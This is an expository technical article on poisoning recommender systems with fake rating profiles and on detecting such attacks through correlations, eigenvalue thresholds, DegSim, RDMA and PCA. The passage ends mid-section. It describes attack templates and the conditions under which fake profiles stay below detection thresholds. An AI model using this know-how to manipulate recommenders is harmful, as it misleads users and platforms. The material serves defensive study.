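# Detecting poisoned data in recommender systems by monitoring feature correlations and accuracy

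## How recommenders are poisoned, and what the proposed check would watch

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Most use collaborative filtering, which draws on records of who rated, clicked or bought each item, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will keep agreeing. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2024) lists YouTube, Netflix, Amazon and Google Play among the services that work this way.

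A recommender learns from its users' data, and anyone with an account can supply some. Data poisoning means adding false data to a learning system's training set to change what it learns. In a recommender, the false data usually come from fake accounts. The ratings or clicks that one such account enters make up a fake profile. Nguyen and colleagues note that sellers who do not want to write the profiles themselves can hire crowd workers for a small fee per rating.

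In 2016 Bo Li and three co-authors suggested that a defender might notice poisoning by tracking correlations and accuracy. They described the idea in two sentences, and what it would mean in practice depends on how a recommender turns ratings into recommendations.

### Filling in a rating matrix

The raw material is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Suppose five people have rated some of five films, P to T, on a scale from 1 to 5:

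| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | – | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | – | 3 | – |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 5 | – | – |
| Eli | – | 2 | 5 | 3 | – |

Real tables are far emptier. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. Those ratings fill roughly 4% of the cells, and the recommender predicts the rest.

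The older way to do it is to look for neighbours. For a user *u*, the system finds the other users whose ratings rise and fall with *u*'s, and averages their opinions of the item in question. The usual measure of likeness is Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

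Here $r_{u,i}$ is *u*'s rating of item *i* and $\bar r_u$ is *u*'s average rating. An item-based recommender compares items in a similar way. To predict a user's rating of an item, it finds other items that the same people rate similarly and uses the user's own ratings of those items.

Matrix factorisation works differently. It gives each user *i* a short vector $u_i$ and each item *j* a short vector $v_j$, and forecasts the rating as the product of the two. To find the vectors it minimises

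$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\left(M_{ij}-u_i\cdot v_j\right)^2+2\lambda_U\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2+2\lambda_V\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2$$

where $M_{ij}$ is a rating and $\Omega$ is the set of filled cells. The first term is the squared error on known ratings. The other two penalise large vectors, and the constants $\lambda$ are normally small. This is the form that Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, set out to attack. A common way to solve it is to hold the item vectors still and solve for the users, then hold the users still and solve for the items, and repeat.

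In the toy table, vectors of length one are enough, so each user and each film needs only a single number. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara get 1, Dan and Eli get −1, and the films P, Q, R, S and T get 2, 1, −2, 0 and −1. Each of the sixteen ratings then equals 3, the midpoint of the scale, plus the user's number times the film's. The same formula predicts the missing ratings. For example, Ana should give S a 3 and T a 2.

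Most sites use these forecasts to rank the items a user has not yet seen and show the top N, rather than showing the forecasts themselves. This is called top-N recommendation. If N is 1, Ana gets S. An item's position matters a great deal because people stop reading early. Lam and Riedl found that the median search through recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 titles.

### Adding one fake profile

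An attacker who wants people like Ana to see T opens an account and rates P 5, Q 4, R 1, S 3 and T 5. T is the target item. The other four are filler items, which a fake profile includes to resemble a genuine user's. Based on the filler items alone, the model would give this account the number 1, the same as Ana's.

With the penalties at zero and the users' numbers held still, the best number for T is

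$$v_T=\frac{\sum_i u_i\,(r_{i,T}-3)}{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

summed over the users who rated it. Before the attack that was Ben alone, which gives −1. The fake profile adds 2 to the top and 1 to the bottom, so the result is (−1 + 2)/2, or 0.5. Ana's forecast for T rises from 2 to 3.5 and overtakes S, and T becomes her recommendation. If every number in the model can adjust, the forecast ends up slightly higher, at about 3.7.

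One account was enough because T had only one genuine rating. If ten people like Ben had rated it 2, the same fake profile would have moved T's number only from −1 to about −0.73, and Ana's forecast would have been 2.27. Lam and Riedl likewise expected items with fewer ratings to be easier to manipulate.

Some of the attack's side effects matter for detection. T's average rating rises from 2 to 3.5, but the forecast for T falls from 4 to 2.5 for Dan and Eli, whose tastes run opposite to Ana's. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) defines prediction shift as the average change in the target's forecast over all users. It also uses the hit ratio, the average likelihood that the target appears in a user's top N. Here the drops for Dan and Eli keep the prediction shift to only 0.3, although the attack did exactly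 what the attacker wanted. With the users' numbers held fixed, the forecasts for P, Q, R and S do not change.

### What attackers want, and how they fill a profile

An attack like this one, which promotes or demotes chosen items, is a targeted attack. Li and colleagues call it an integrity attack and define the attacker's gain as a weighted sum of the forecasts for the chosen items, over all genuine users. An availability attack aims to make recommendations worse in general, and the attacker's gain is the total squared change in the forecasts for all the unfilled cells. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) associates general sabotage with the platform's competitors and targeted manipulation with individual vendors. Targeted attacks are harder to notice, according to *Spattack* (2025), a paper on poisoning recommenders whose training is spread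 over users' devices.

An attacker can also combine the two aims. Li and colleagues add the two gains together with a weight on each, and allow the weight on general damage to be negative. With a negative weight, the attacker promotes an item while trying to keep the other predictions unchanged, which the paper calls leaving a "light trace". A check that looks for a fall in accuracy may therefore miss this kind of attack.

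An attacker must also fill in the profile, and for years attacks in the literature did this with fixed templates. Each template gives the target the highest rating on the scale, or the lowest if the attacker wants to demote it.

- **Random.** The filler ratings scatter around the average of all ratings in the system. Lam and Riedl drew them from a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, to match MovieLens, and rated every film outside the target set.
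- **Average.** Each filler rating scatters around that item's own average. The attacker has to know those averages, but many sites publish them.
- **Popular-item, or "bandwagon".** The profile gives top marks to a handful of best-sellers and random ratings to some other items. Since so many people have rated the best-sellers, the profile overlaps with almost everyone, and the attacker needs no inside data to know which titles to pick.

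Mobasher and colleagues add a segmented version of the bandwagon attack, in which fake profiles give top marks to items that one group of users loves. An author using it to promote a children's fantasy book would choose Harry Potter, not gardening books. The fake profile in the toy example is closest to this attack, though it also matches its group's dislikes.

The effect of an attack depends on both the template and the recommender. Lam and Riedl promoted 22 films with 100 fake profiles, a poisoning ratio (fake profiles divided by genuine users) of 1.3%. Under a recommender that compares users, the expected number of those films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5 with the average template and about 10 with the random one. Under an item-based recommender, it stayed below one with either template. An attacker can write whole rows of the ratings table, but an item-based recommender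 compares columns, where the attacker can only add to entries that come mostly from other people.

Much smaller attacks can still have an effect. *IndirectAD* (2025) raised the exposure of target items at poisoning ratios as low as 0.05%, or one fake profile for every two thousand genuine users, on four public datasets and three recommender models. The experiments did not test the attack against a working platform's fraud and bot detection.

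Templates always produce the same pattern, which is easy to look for once a defender knows it. Wang and colleagues see this as the reason research moved on to more sophisticated attacks. In an optimised attack, software searches for the fake ratings that would best serve the attacker's objective once the recommender has trained on them. Li and colleagues built attacks of this kind, including one whose fake profiles stay close to the habits of ordinary users, and they made their suggestion about defence with optimised profiles in mind.

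### The 2016 suggestion

The paper suggests this check briefly in its closing section. Because the attacker optimises the poisoned data for a malicious objective, "the correlations among features within a feature vector may change" and differ from those of normal cases. A possible defence is therefore "tracking and detecting deviations in the feature correlations and other accuracy metrics". The paper adds that combining several models, or training on random samples of the data, might reduce the influence of the poison, but it doesn't develop these ideas further.

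The experiments did not test the proposed check. They recorded how far the attack moved the forecasts, how it changed the target's average rating, and whether a statistical test could identify the items the fake accounts had rated. No experiment tracked a correlation among features. The plotted error measures the distance between the poisoned forecasts and those of a model trained only on clean data, not the accuracy of the forecasts. A platform under attack could not calculate this error because it has no such clean model.

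The general idea was not new either. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005), Burke, Mobasher and colleagues had already divided detection into spotting activity patterns typical of an attack and spotting changes in the system's performance. They called the second approach "intriguing, but perhaps more difficult to realize", because Lam and Riedl had shown that an attack can be effective without noticeably lowering overall accuracy.

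The paper's phrase "other accuracy metrics" treats a correlation as a kind of accuracy, which it ordinarily is not. The paper also does not define "feature vector". In machine learning, a feature vector generally describes one case. If the case is a user, the features are that user's ratings of the various items, and correlations among features are correlations between *items*. That is probably the most literal reading, but most work on fake profiles compares *users* with one another. In a paper about matrix factorisation, "features" could just as well mean the entries of the learned vectors. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) describes a detector that monitors those entries.

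Researchers have also long used hand-designed features to describe each account. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lists half a dozen, including DegSim, an account's average correlation with its nearest neighbours, and rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA). RDMA divides the gap between each of the account's ratings and the item's average by the number of ratings the item has, then averages the results. A defender could track the correlations between such statistics, or just the statistics themselves.

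The term "accuracy metrics" is also ambiguous. It could mean a single score for the whole system, such as the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the gap between predicted and actual ratings, or a separate score for each item. A platform would compute either one on held-out data, the ratings it had kept out of training.

Each of these readings gives a different detector. The toy attack makes the differences visible, with accuracy measured, for simplicity, on the sixteen genuine ratings:

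| What the defender tracks | What the fake profile does to it | What an alarm would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between users | The fake matches Ana at 1.0, as Cara does | Accounts |
| Items that occur together | Q and T share a user for the first time | Pairs of items |
| Learned item vectors | T's number goes from −1 to 0.5 | Items |
| RDMA, account by account | The fake scores 0.28, within the genuine range | Accounts |
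| One overall accuracy score | MAE goes from 0 to 0.09 | A whole training run |
| Accuracy item by item | T's error goes from 0 to 1.5; the rest stay at 0 | Items |

The overall score and the item scores both include Ben's rating of T, which the model now misses by 1.5 points. The overall score spreads this error over sixteen ratings, so it barely shows, and over a million ratings it would be negligible.

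The ranking of the detectors changes with other attacks. If an attacker copies a genuine user's entire row and adds a 5 for the target, a check between users finds two almost identical rows, which is suspicious. A check on item pairs finds only what one more ordinary user would have contributed, except in the pairs that include the target. If a saboteur instead floods the system with random ratings and has no target, no item need stand out, and the overall score, which was useless in the earlier case, may be the best signal available. The 2016 suggestion could refer to more than one check, so whether it works depends on which one is meant.

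### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score, and the defender flags every case above some threshold. The detection rate (also called recall) is the share of fake cases that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fake.

The toy table's six rows are too few to evaluate RDMA as a detector, but they show how detection rate, false alarm rate and precision can differ. Dan scores 0.45, Ben 0.31, the fake profile 0.28, Eli 0.24, Ana 0.21 and Cara 0.11. Fake profiles typically score high, as Zhang and colleagues report, but here Dan scores highest because he belongs to a minority that disagrees about P. Ben comes second, mostly because he gave T an honest 2 and the attacker has since moved T's average away from that rating. A threshold of 0.30 flags Dan and Ben and misses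 the attacker, so the detection rate is 0% and the false alarm rate is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the detection rate to 100% and leaves the false alarm rate at 40%, but only one of the three flagged profiles is fake, so precision is one in three.

Lowering a threshold can raise the detection rate and the false alarm rate but never reduce them. Precision also depends on the share of cases that are fake. On a live platform, where fakes are rare, precision can be poor even when the false alarm rate is low. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future detectors keep precision high while improving recall, because wrongly flagging genuine users drives them away and costs money.

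Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A value of 1 means every fake scores higher than every genuine profile, and 0.5 is chance. In the toy example, the fake scores higher than three of the five genuine users, so the AUC is 0.6.

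All of these measures depend on what counts as a case. A case is an account for a check on users, an item for a check on item vectors, and one retraining of the model for a check on overall accuracy. The detection rate of an accuracy check is therefore the share of poisoned training runs it flags, and even a perfect score would not show the defender which accounts to close or which items to inspect.

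## Why fake profiles change correlations, and when the change is too small to see

Fake profiles that share a template and a target resemble one another more than they resemble genuine users. This similarity alone can create correlations between items that were previously uncorrelated. Simple algebra gives the size of the effect. Chance also produces correlations, so an attack stands out only if it is large enough.

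### The covariance of a mixed population

Suppose at first that every user has rated all $p$ items, so that a profile is a list of $p$ numbers. The covariance of two items is the product of a user's deviations from the two items' average ratings, averaged over all users. It is positive when users who rate one item above its average tend to do the same with the other. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two items' standard deviations gives their correlation. A covariance matrix holds the covariance of every pair of items, with each item's variance on the diagonal.

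Now let a share $e$ of the profiles be fake, and let the average fake profile differ from the average genuine one by a vector $d$, with one entry per item. The overall average then lies $e\,d$ away from the genuine average and $(1-e)\,d$ away from the fake one. A genuine user's deviation from the overall average therefore has two parts: a personal deviation from the genuine average, and the fixed offset. The personal parts average to zero, so the cross-products cancel and the genuine group contributes $\Sigma_G+e^2dd^{\top}$. Here $\Sigma_G$ is the covariance among genuine users and $dd^{\top}$ is the table of all products of two entries of $d$. In the same way, the fake group contributes $\Sigma_F+(1-e)^2dd^{\top}$. Weighting the groups by their shares gives

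$$\Sigma=(1-e)\,\Sigma_G+e\,\Sigma_F+e(1-e)\,dd^{\top}$$

because $(1-e)e^2+e(1-e)^2=e(1-e)$. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, derive the same formula for poisoned images.

The first term is the genuine covariance, scaled down slightly. The second reflects differences among the fake profiles, and it is zero if they are all identical. The third comes from the difference between the groups' average ratings, so it appears even if ratings within each group are uncorrelated.

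For example, suppose genuine users rate two films independently, with an average of 3 and a variance of 1, and every fake profile gives both films a 5. Then $d=(2,2)$ and every entry of $dd^{\top}$ is 4. If 10% of the profiles are fake, the third term adds 0.36 to each variance and to the covariance, and the correlation rises from 0 to 0.29. At 1% it rises to about 0.04, and at 0.1% to 0.004.

With 10,000 users, the measured correlation between two unrelated films is typically about 0.01 away from zero. A correlation of 0.04 would be suspicious if the defender knew which pair to check, but 1,700 films form 1.4 million pairs, and dozens of them would reach 0.04 by chance.

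Looking at all the pairs together helps because the third term is concentrated along one direction. Along any unit vector $v$, it adds $e(1-e)(d\cdot v)^2$ to the variance. This is largest along $d$, where it equals $e(1-e)\lVert d\rVert^2$, and zero at right angles to $d$. A coordinated group of fakes therefore stretches the cloud of profiles along $d$. If each fake differs from the genuine average in its own way, the differences mostly cancel in $d$, and the second term spreads the extra variance thinly over many directions.

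The relevant directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and several detectors of fake profiles use it.

### A threshold for the largest eigenvalue

Suppose ratings are pure noise, with variance $s^2$ in every direction and in both groups. The true largest eigenvalue is then $s^2$ without an attack and $s^2+e(1-e)\lVert d\rVert^2$ with one. But a defender has only a sample of $n$ users, and among so many directions, some vary more than others by chance. When $p$ and $n$ are both large, the sample's largest eigenvalue under pure noise is near $s^2(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$. For 1,700 items and 10,000 users, this is 1.99$s^2$, almost twice the true value.

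Small additions disappear into this spread. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, studied the "spiked" model, in which a few directions have extra variance and all the others have the same amount. They found a sharp transition. The largest sample eigenvalue separates from the noise only if

$$e(1-e)\lVert d\rVert^2>s^2\sqrt{p/n}$$

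in the notation used here. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data, and they conjectured the same critical value for real data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved it for real data that need not follow a bell curve, which matters for ratings on a five-point scale. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 variables that could only be −1 or 1 and 2,000 samples, the theory predicted top eigenvalues of 4.67 and 3.75, and the simulation gave 4.67 and 3.76.

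For 1,700 items and 10,000 users, $\sqrt{p/n}$ is 0.412. The squared length of $d$ must then exceed about 42$s^2$ at a poisoning ratio of 1%, and about 413$s^2$ at 0.1%. (At such low levels the poisoning ratio and $e$ are practically equal.) If $s$ is one rating point, the fakes must differ from genuine users by two points on at least 11 films at 1%, and on at least 104 at 0.1%. A profile that is normal except for one target rated two points too high has a squared length of only 4.

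Whether the attack can be seen therefore depends heavily on the attacker's template. With Lam and Riedl's average template, $d$ is zero except at the targets. If the 22 films they promoted started near the site's average of 3.6, the squared length of $d$ was about 36$s^2$, taking $s$ as 1.1 points. The threshold for a site of that size and 100 fake profiles is about 51$s^2$, so the attack would have stayed hidden even in a complete table. The random template centres every filler rating on the overall average rather than on each film's own. If films' averages typically differ from the overall average by half a point, the squared length is around 700$s^2$, far above the threshold.

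Below the threshold, the top eigenvector doesn't reveal the attack either. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang, 2026) describes the standard result for a closely related model: the eigenvector's overlap with the hidden direction shrinks to zero as the matrix grows. Above the threshold, the overlap grows gradually with the added variance. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a formula for the overlap, which it attributes to Johnstone and Lu. If the added variance is $\omega s^2$ and $c=p/n$, the squared cosine of the angle between the eigenvector and the hidden direction is $(\omega^2-c)/(\omega^2+c\,\omega)$. In the example, an attack that adds 0.5$s^2$ is above the threshold of 0.412$s^2$, but the squared cosine is only 0.24 and the largest eigenvalue rises from 1.99$s^2$ to 2.01$s^2$. Doubling the added variance to $s^2$ raises the squared cosine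 to 0.71.

Identifying the fake accounts requires a larger gap between the two groups than detecting that something is wrong. Tran and colleagues prove that the top eigenvector separates two groups almost completely if the squared length of $d$ is at least $6\sigma^2/e$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance in any direction within either group. When $e$ is 1%, this threshold is $600\sigma^2$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the constant 6 is not the smallest possible. Still, in their image experiments, the method failed on raw pixels because they varied too much, but it worked on features that a trained network had computed from the pixels.

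### What changes with real ratings

The thresholds so far assume that every user has rated every item. MovieLens 100K, a standard test dataset, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, according to *Asymptotic Theory for Estimating the Singular Vectors and Values* (2015), so about 6% of its cells are filled. Even a group of 3,036 Netflix users with more than 700 ratings each had filled only half of a table of 1,034 films, according to *Matrix Completion via Residual Spectral Matching* (2024).

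Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Limiting eigen-structure of spiked sample covariance matrices under missing observations*, work out the effect of such gaps. Suppose each rating is present with probability $\theta$, independently of everything else, and a missing one counts as zero after centring, which amounts to filling in the item's average. The covariance matrix becomes

$$\theta^2\,\Sigma+(\theta-\theta^2)\,\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)$$

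where $\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)$ keeps the variances and sets everything else to zero. Variances shrink by a factor of $\theta$, but covariances shrink by $\theta^2$, because both ratings have to be present. As Cheng and colleagues point out, this can turn a visible direction into an invisible one.

If $d$ is spread over many items and the fakes have as many gaps as genuine users, the required squared length grows by a factor of $1/\theta$. With 6.3% of the cells filled, the thresholds in the example rise from 42$s^2$ to about 660$s^2$, and from 413$s^2$ to about 6,550$s^2$. If $s$ is one point, a threshold of 6,550$s^2$ means that the fakes' tastes must differ from the genuine average by two points on more than 1,600 of the 1,700 films. MovieLens 100K also has only 943 users, not 10,000, so the threshold at 1% would be 135$s^2$ even in a complete table.

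These figures still assume that ratings go missing at random, but people choose what to watch and rate, so popularity is very uneven. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* that the top 20% of items on the Chinese review site Douban receive 86.3% of all interactions. They trained three kinds of recommender on click data and found that the strongest direction in the predicted scores matched item popularity almost exactly, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. Lyubinin (2025) shows in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* that the match can be weaker when popularity does not follow a power law, the steep curve that Lin and colleagues assume.

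This direction can be much stronger than an attack. In Lin and colleagues' MovieLens data, its squared singular value (the equivalent of an eigenvalue for data that are not centred) is about 560,000. A hundred fake profiles with a hundred clicks each can add at most 10,000 to that. The fake profiles in a bandwagon attack include best-sellers, so much of the attack's variance lies in this same direction, where genuine variance is greatest.

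Genuine tastes also create large eigenvalues. When Khawar and Zhang (2019), in *Cleaned Similarity for Better Memory-Based Recommenders*, shuffled the entries in each column of a ratings table, the eigenvalues closely followed the law for pure noise. In unshuffled MovieLens data, Khawar and Zhang (2018), in *Matrix Factorization Equals Efficient Co-occurrence Representation*, found eigenvalues far above the noise range. In the 2019 experiments, a recommender worked best when it kept the top 400 directions and discarded the rest. An attack strong enough to rise above the noise may therefore be one direction among hundreds of genuine ones, and its eigenvalue need not be close to the largest.

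Uneven variance also raises the threshold itself. In the general version that Cheng and colleagues use, a direction with total variance $\alpha$ is visible only if

$$\frac{p}{n}\cdot\text{average of }\frac{t^2}{(\alpha-t)^2}<1$$

where $t$ runs over the variances in the other directions and $\alpha$ is larger than all of them. When every $t$ equals $s^2$, this reduces to the earlier rule, and $\alpha$ must exceed 1.41$s^2$ in the example. If half the directions have variance 0.5$s^2$ and half 1.5$s^2$, $\alpha$ must exceed about 1.94$s^2$, although the average noise is the same.

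### Moving an average without a visible trace

A result from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad, is more encouraging for defenders. Outliers that move an average also add variance (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). If a share $e$ of the profiles moves the average by $\delta$ in some direction, those profiles must lie, on average, at least $\delta/e$ from the true average in that direction. They therefore add at least $e(\delta/e)^2=\delta^2/e$ to the variance. Producing the same shift with half as many fakes doubles this minimum.

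The extra variance can reveal a group of fake profiles even when no single one looks unusual. With 1,700 items, noise alone places a genuine profile about 41$s$ from the average profile. At the 1% threshold, $d$ is about 6.5$s$ long, which raises a fake profile's typical distance to only about 42$s$. Diakonikolas and Kane note that outliers scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from genuine data, but that they also largely cancel out and barely move the average.

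Conversely, if no direction has unusually high variance, the average cannot have moved far. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) uses this fact in an algorithm that accepts the average when the largest eigenvalue is small enough and otherwise filters out suspicious points. In the example, an attack at the 1% threshold moves the average profile by only about 0.065$s$ across all 1,700 films combined.

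This guarantee applies to complete profiles, but an item's average rating depends only on the people who rated it. If a film on a site with 10,000 users has 20 genuine ratings that average 3, ten fake accounts that rate it 5 will raise its average to 3.67. Those accounts are only 0.1% of the site's total but make up a third of the film's raters.

The attack barely changes the covariance matrix for the whole site. If missing ratings count as zero after centring, the film's variance is the sum of its squared deviations divided by 10,000. With honest ratings that have a variance of 1, the attack raises the film's variance from 0.002 to about 0.005. This is still among the lowest in a table that is 6% full, where a typical film has a variance of about 0.06. Noise alone pushes the largest eigenvalue to about 0.12, and the ten ratings of the target film can add no more than 0.004 to any eigenvalue.

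Using correlations instead of covariances puts all films on the same scale, but it also magnifies the effect of chance overlaps. If two films have 20 ratings each and only one user rated both, giving each a rating one standard deviation above average, that user gives the films a correlation of about 0.05, more than the 0.04 that a 1% attack produced in the two-film example.

Other methods may still detect an attack that does not affect the largest eigenvalue. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) reviews work showing that when the hidden direction involves only a small share of the variables, an exhaustive search can sometimes find it below the threshold, though the running time grows exponentially with problem size. Checking items one at a time takes far less computation. For the film with 20 genuine ratings, comparing its average with the earlier one would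 reveal a jump from 3 to 3.67.

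## Checking correlations between users

A defender can also compare accounts rather than items, since the fake profiles in an attack usually come from the same software. Two long-standing checks do this. One measures how closely each account resembles its nearest neighbours, and the other measures how each account fits the main patterns of taste across the site.

### Similarity to the nearest neighbours

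DegSim, short for degree of similarity with top neighbours, is the simpler check. The defender computes Pearson's correlation between an account *u* and every other account, keeps the *k* highest values and averages them:

$$\text{DegSim}(u)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in N_k(u)}\text{sim}(u,v)$$

Here $N_k(u)$ is the set of the *k* accounts most similar to *u*.

Suppose Finn, Gita and Hugo have each rated five films. An attacker who wants to promote film E enters the same profile three times, with filler ratings that round off each film's average:

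| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gita | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hugo | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Each of three fakes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Finn and Gita correlate at 0.6, Gita and Hugo at 0.3, and Finn and Hugo at 0.1. The fakes correlate at 1 with one another, at 0.42 with Gita, and negatively with Finn and Hugo. If *k* is 2, DegSim is 1 for each fake, 0.51 for Gita, 0.35 for Finn and 0.2 for Hugo. Gita's score was 0.45 before the attack, and it rose because one of her two nearest neighbours is now a fake. If *k* is 3, each fake's nearest neighbours include Gita, and its score drops to 0.81.

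The choice of *k* matters on real data too. *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2015) uses 20 neighbours. A 1% attack on the 943 users of MovieLens 100K adds nine fake accounts, so at most eight of a fake's 20 neighbours can be other fakes.

The fake profiles in the example have high DegSim, as some researchers have expected of fake profiles in general. Zhou and colleagues expect the opposite for the random and average templates, and look for fakes among the accounts with very low DegSim. Both expectations can be right, because the score depends on two things the attacker controls.

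One is the scatter in the filler ratings. Suppose each filler rating equals the film's average plus random scatter with variance $s^2$, and the averages themselves vary from film to film with variance $V$. Two long fake profiles that rate the same films then have an expected correlation of about

$$\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

With no scatter, the correlation is 1, as in the table. If films' averages typically lie half a point from the overall average and the scatter is 1.1 points, the correlation is only 0.17. With the random template, which ignores the films' averages, it is 0.

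The other is the choice of films. A fake profile that rates 5% of the 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K contains 84 fillers, and two such profiles with randomly chosen fillers will have about four in common. Genuine users overlap far more because they watch the same hits. Some implementations count unrated films as zeros, so the overlap itself contributes to the correlation. If we consider only which films each account has rated, two users with 84 ratings each and 30 films in common correlate at about 0.32, while two random selections of 84 films correlate at about 0 on average.

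If the defender uses only the films that both accounts have rated, small overlaps can produce high correlations by chance. Suppose a profile's ratings are pure noise and it shares ten films with each of 942 other users. Its 20 highest correlations will average about 0.73. With 50 shared films, the average falls to about 0.34. A short profile can therefore get a high DegSim without resembling any other user's.

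A defender who does not know the attacker's template doesn't know which end of the scale to inspect. Zhou and colleagues deal with this for bandwagon and segmented attacks by replacing DegSim with a variant that treats both ends as suspicious. It calculates DegSim once for each value on the rating scale, keeping only the ratings with that value and setting the rest to zero. The variant then adds up how far each result lies from the average over all users:

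$$\text{DegSim}'(u)=\sum_{r}\left|\text{DegSim}_r(u)-\overline{\text{DegSim}_r}\right|$$

For random and average attacks, they combine ordinary DegSim with RDMA, the measure of disagreement with items' average ratings. An account goes into a pool of suspects if its DegSim is below the average and its RDMA is above 0.6 times the average. These limits are deliberately loose. A second stage then finds the film with the most top marks from accounts in the pool. If the film has more than six of these marks, this stage flags every account in the pool that gave it one, then repeats the search. For attacks that demote a film, it counts the lowest marks instead.

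This combination detected every fake in most of the simulated attacks, with false alarm rates below 0.1% when there was one target. But Zhou and colleagues had tuned the thresholds to keep both missed fakes and false alarms low in these same experiments. The second stage also relies on many fakes sharing a target. It flags a film only if at least seven suspects give it top marks, so it misses targets with fewer, and it would remove the accounts of seven genuine suspects who all love the same popular film.

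The paper also compares this detector with one based on singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA. The comparison is a useful check on the geometry of fake profiles, because it varies the length of the profiles while keeping the number of fakes at 100:

| Items rated per fake | SVD detector's AUC, random template | SVD detector's AUC, average template |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.974 | 0.961 |
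| 100 | 0.998 | 0.958 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.684 |
| All | 1.000 | 0.514 |

Each extra rating can make a random-template profile differ more from the typical user, but it moves an average-template profile closer. When average-template fakes rate every item, the detector does little better than chance. This agrees with the covariance formula, in which only the difference between the average fake user and the average genuine user adds a new direction.

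In the same tests, a good ranking did not guarantee good detection. At 20 items per fake, the SVD detector's AUC for the average template was 0.961, but its detection rate was under 4%. Most fakes ranked as more suspicious than most genuine users, but nearly all of them missed the cut-off for being flagged.

### Treating users as variables

Mehta, Hofmann and Fankhauser (2007), in *Lies and propaganda*, proposed a detector that considers all accounts together. Earlier detectors, in their assessment, had low precision and needed a large amount of training data. Theirs needs no labelled examples of fake profiles. It applies PCA, but with the table turned on its side, so that each user is a variable and each item is an observation:

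1. Standardise the ratings, so that generous and harsh raters are on the same scale.
2. Compute the covariance between every pair of users. For MovieLens 100K, this gives a table with 943 rows and 943 columns.
3. Find the components with the largest eigenvalues. Each component has one coefficient per user, which measures how strongly that user takes part in the pattern.
4. For each user, square the coefficients in the first few components and add them up.
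5. Sort the users by this total and flag a preset number with the *smallest* totals.

A simplified case shows why looking for a coordinated group among the smallest coefficients can work. Suppose 100 genuine users form two camps of 50, with correlations of 0.3 within a camp and 0.1 between camps. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 49 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.1, or 20.7. Its component represents the opinions that everyone shares, and every user has a coefficient of 0.1. The next eigenvalue is 10.7, and its component contrasts the two camps, with coefficients of 0.1 for one camp and −0.1 for the other. Each user's squared coefficients on the two components add up to 0.02.

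If an attacker now adds ten fakes that correlate at 0.2 with one another and at 0 with genuine users, the fakes form a separate component. Its eigenvalue is only 2.8, so the detector doesn't use it. The fakes don't contribute to the two leading components, so their totals are zero, and a defender who flags the ten smallest totals catches all ten.

In the example, the detector finds the fake profiles because they have so little in common with everyone else. The usual explanation of the method is different: fake profiles are highly correlated with one another, which would make them redundant variables that could be dropped without losing much information. But the fakes in the example are no more alike than genuine users are on average.

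The PCA ranking can fail when fakes are very similar to each other. Twenty identical fakes would have an eigenvalue of 20, which puts their component ahead of the contrast between the camps. If the detector uses two components, each fake's total is 0.05 and each genuine user's is 0.01, so the detector flags twenty genuine users instead of the fakes. A simple search for duplicate profiles would catch this crude attack, but it shows that the PCA ranking does not directly measure similarity among fakes.

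### How many accounts to flag

Mehta's group reported high accuracy. *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (Mehta, 2007) presents two statistical methods that recommender systems can easily add. The group's work also included a detector that uses probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA) to sort users into overlapping clusters and then discards the tightest one.

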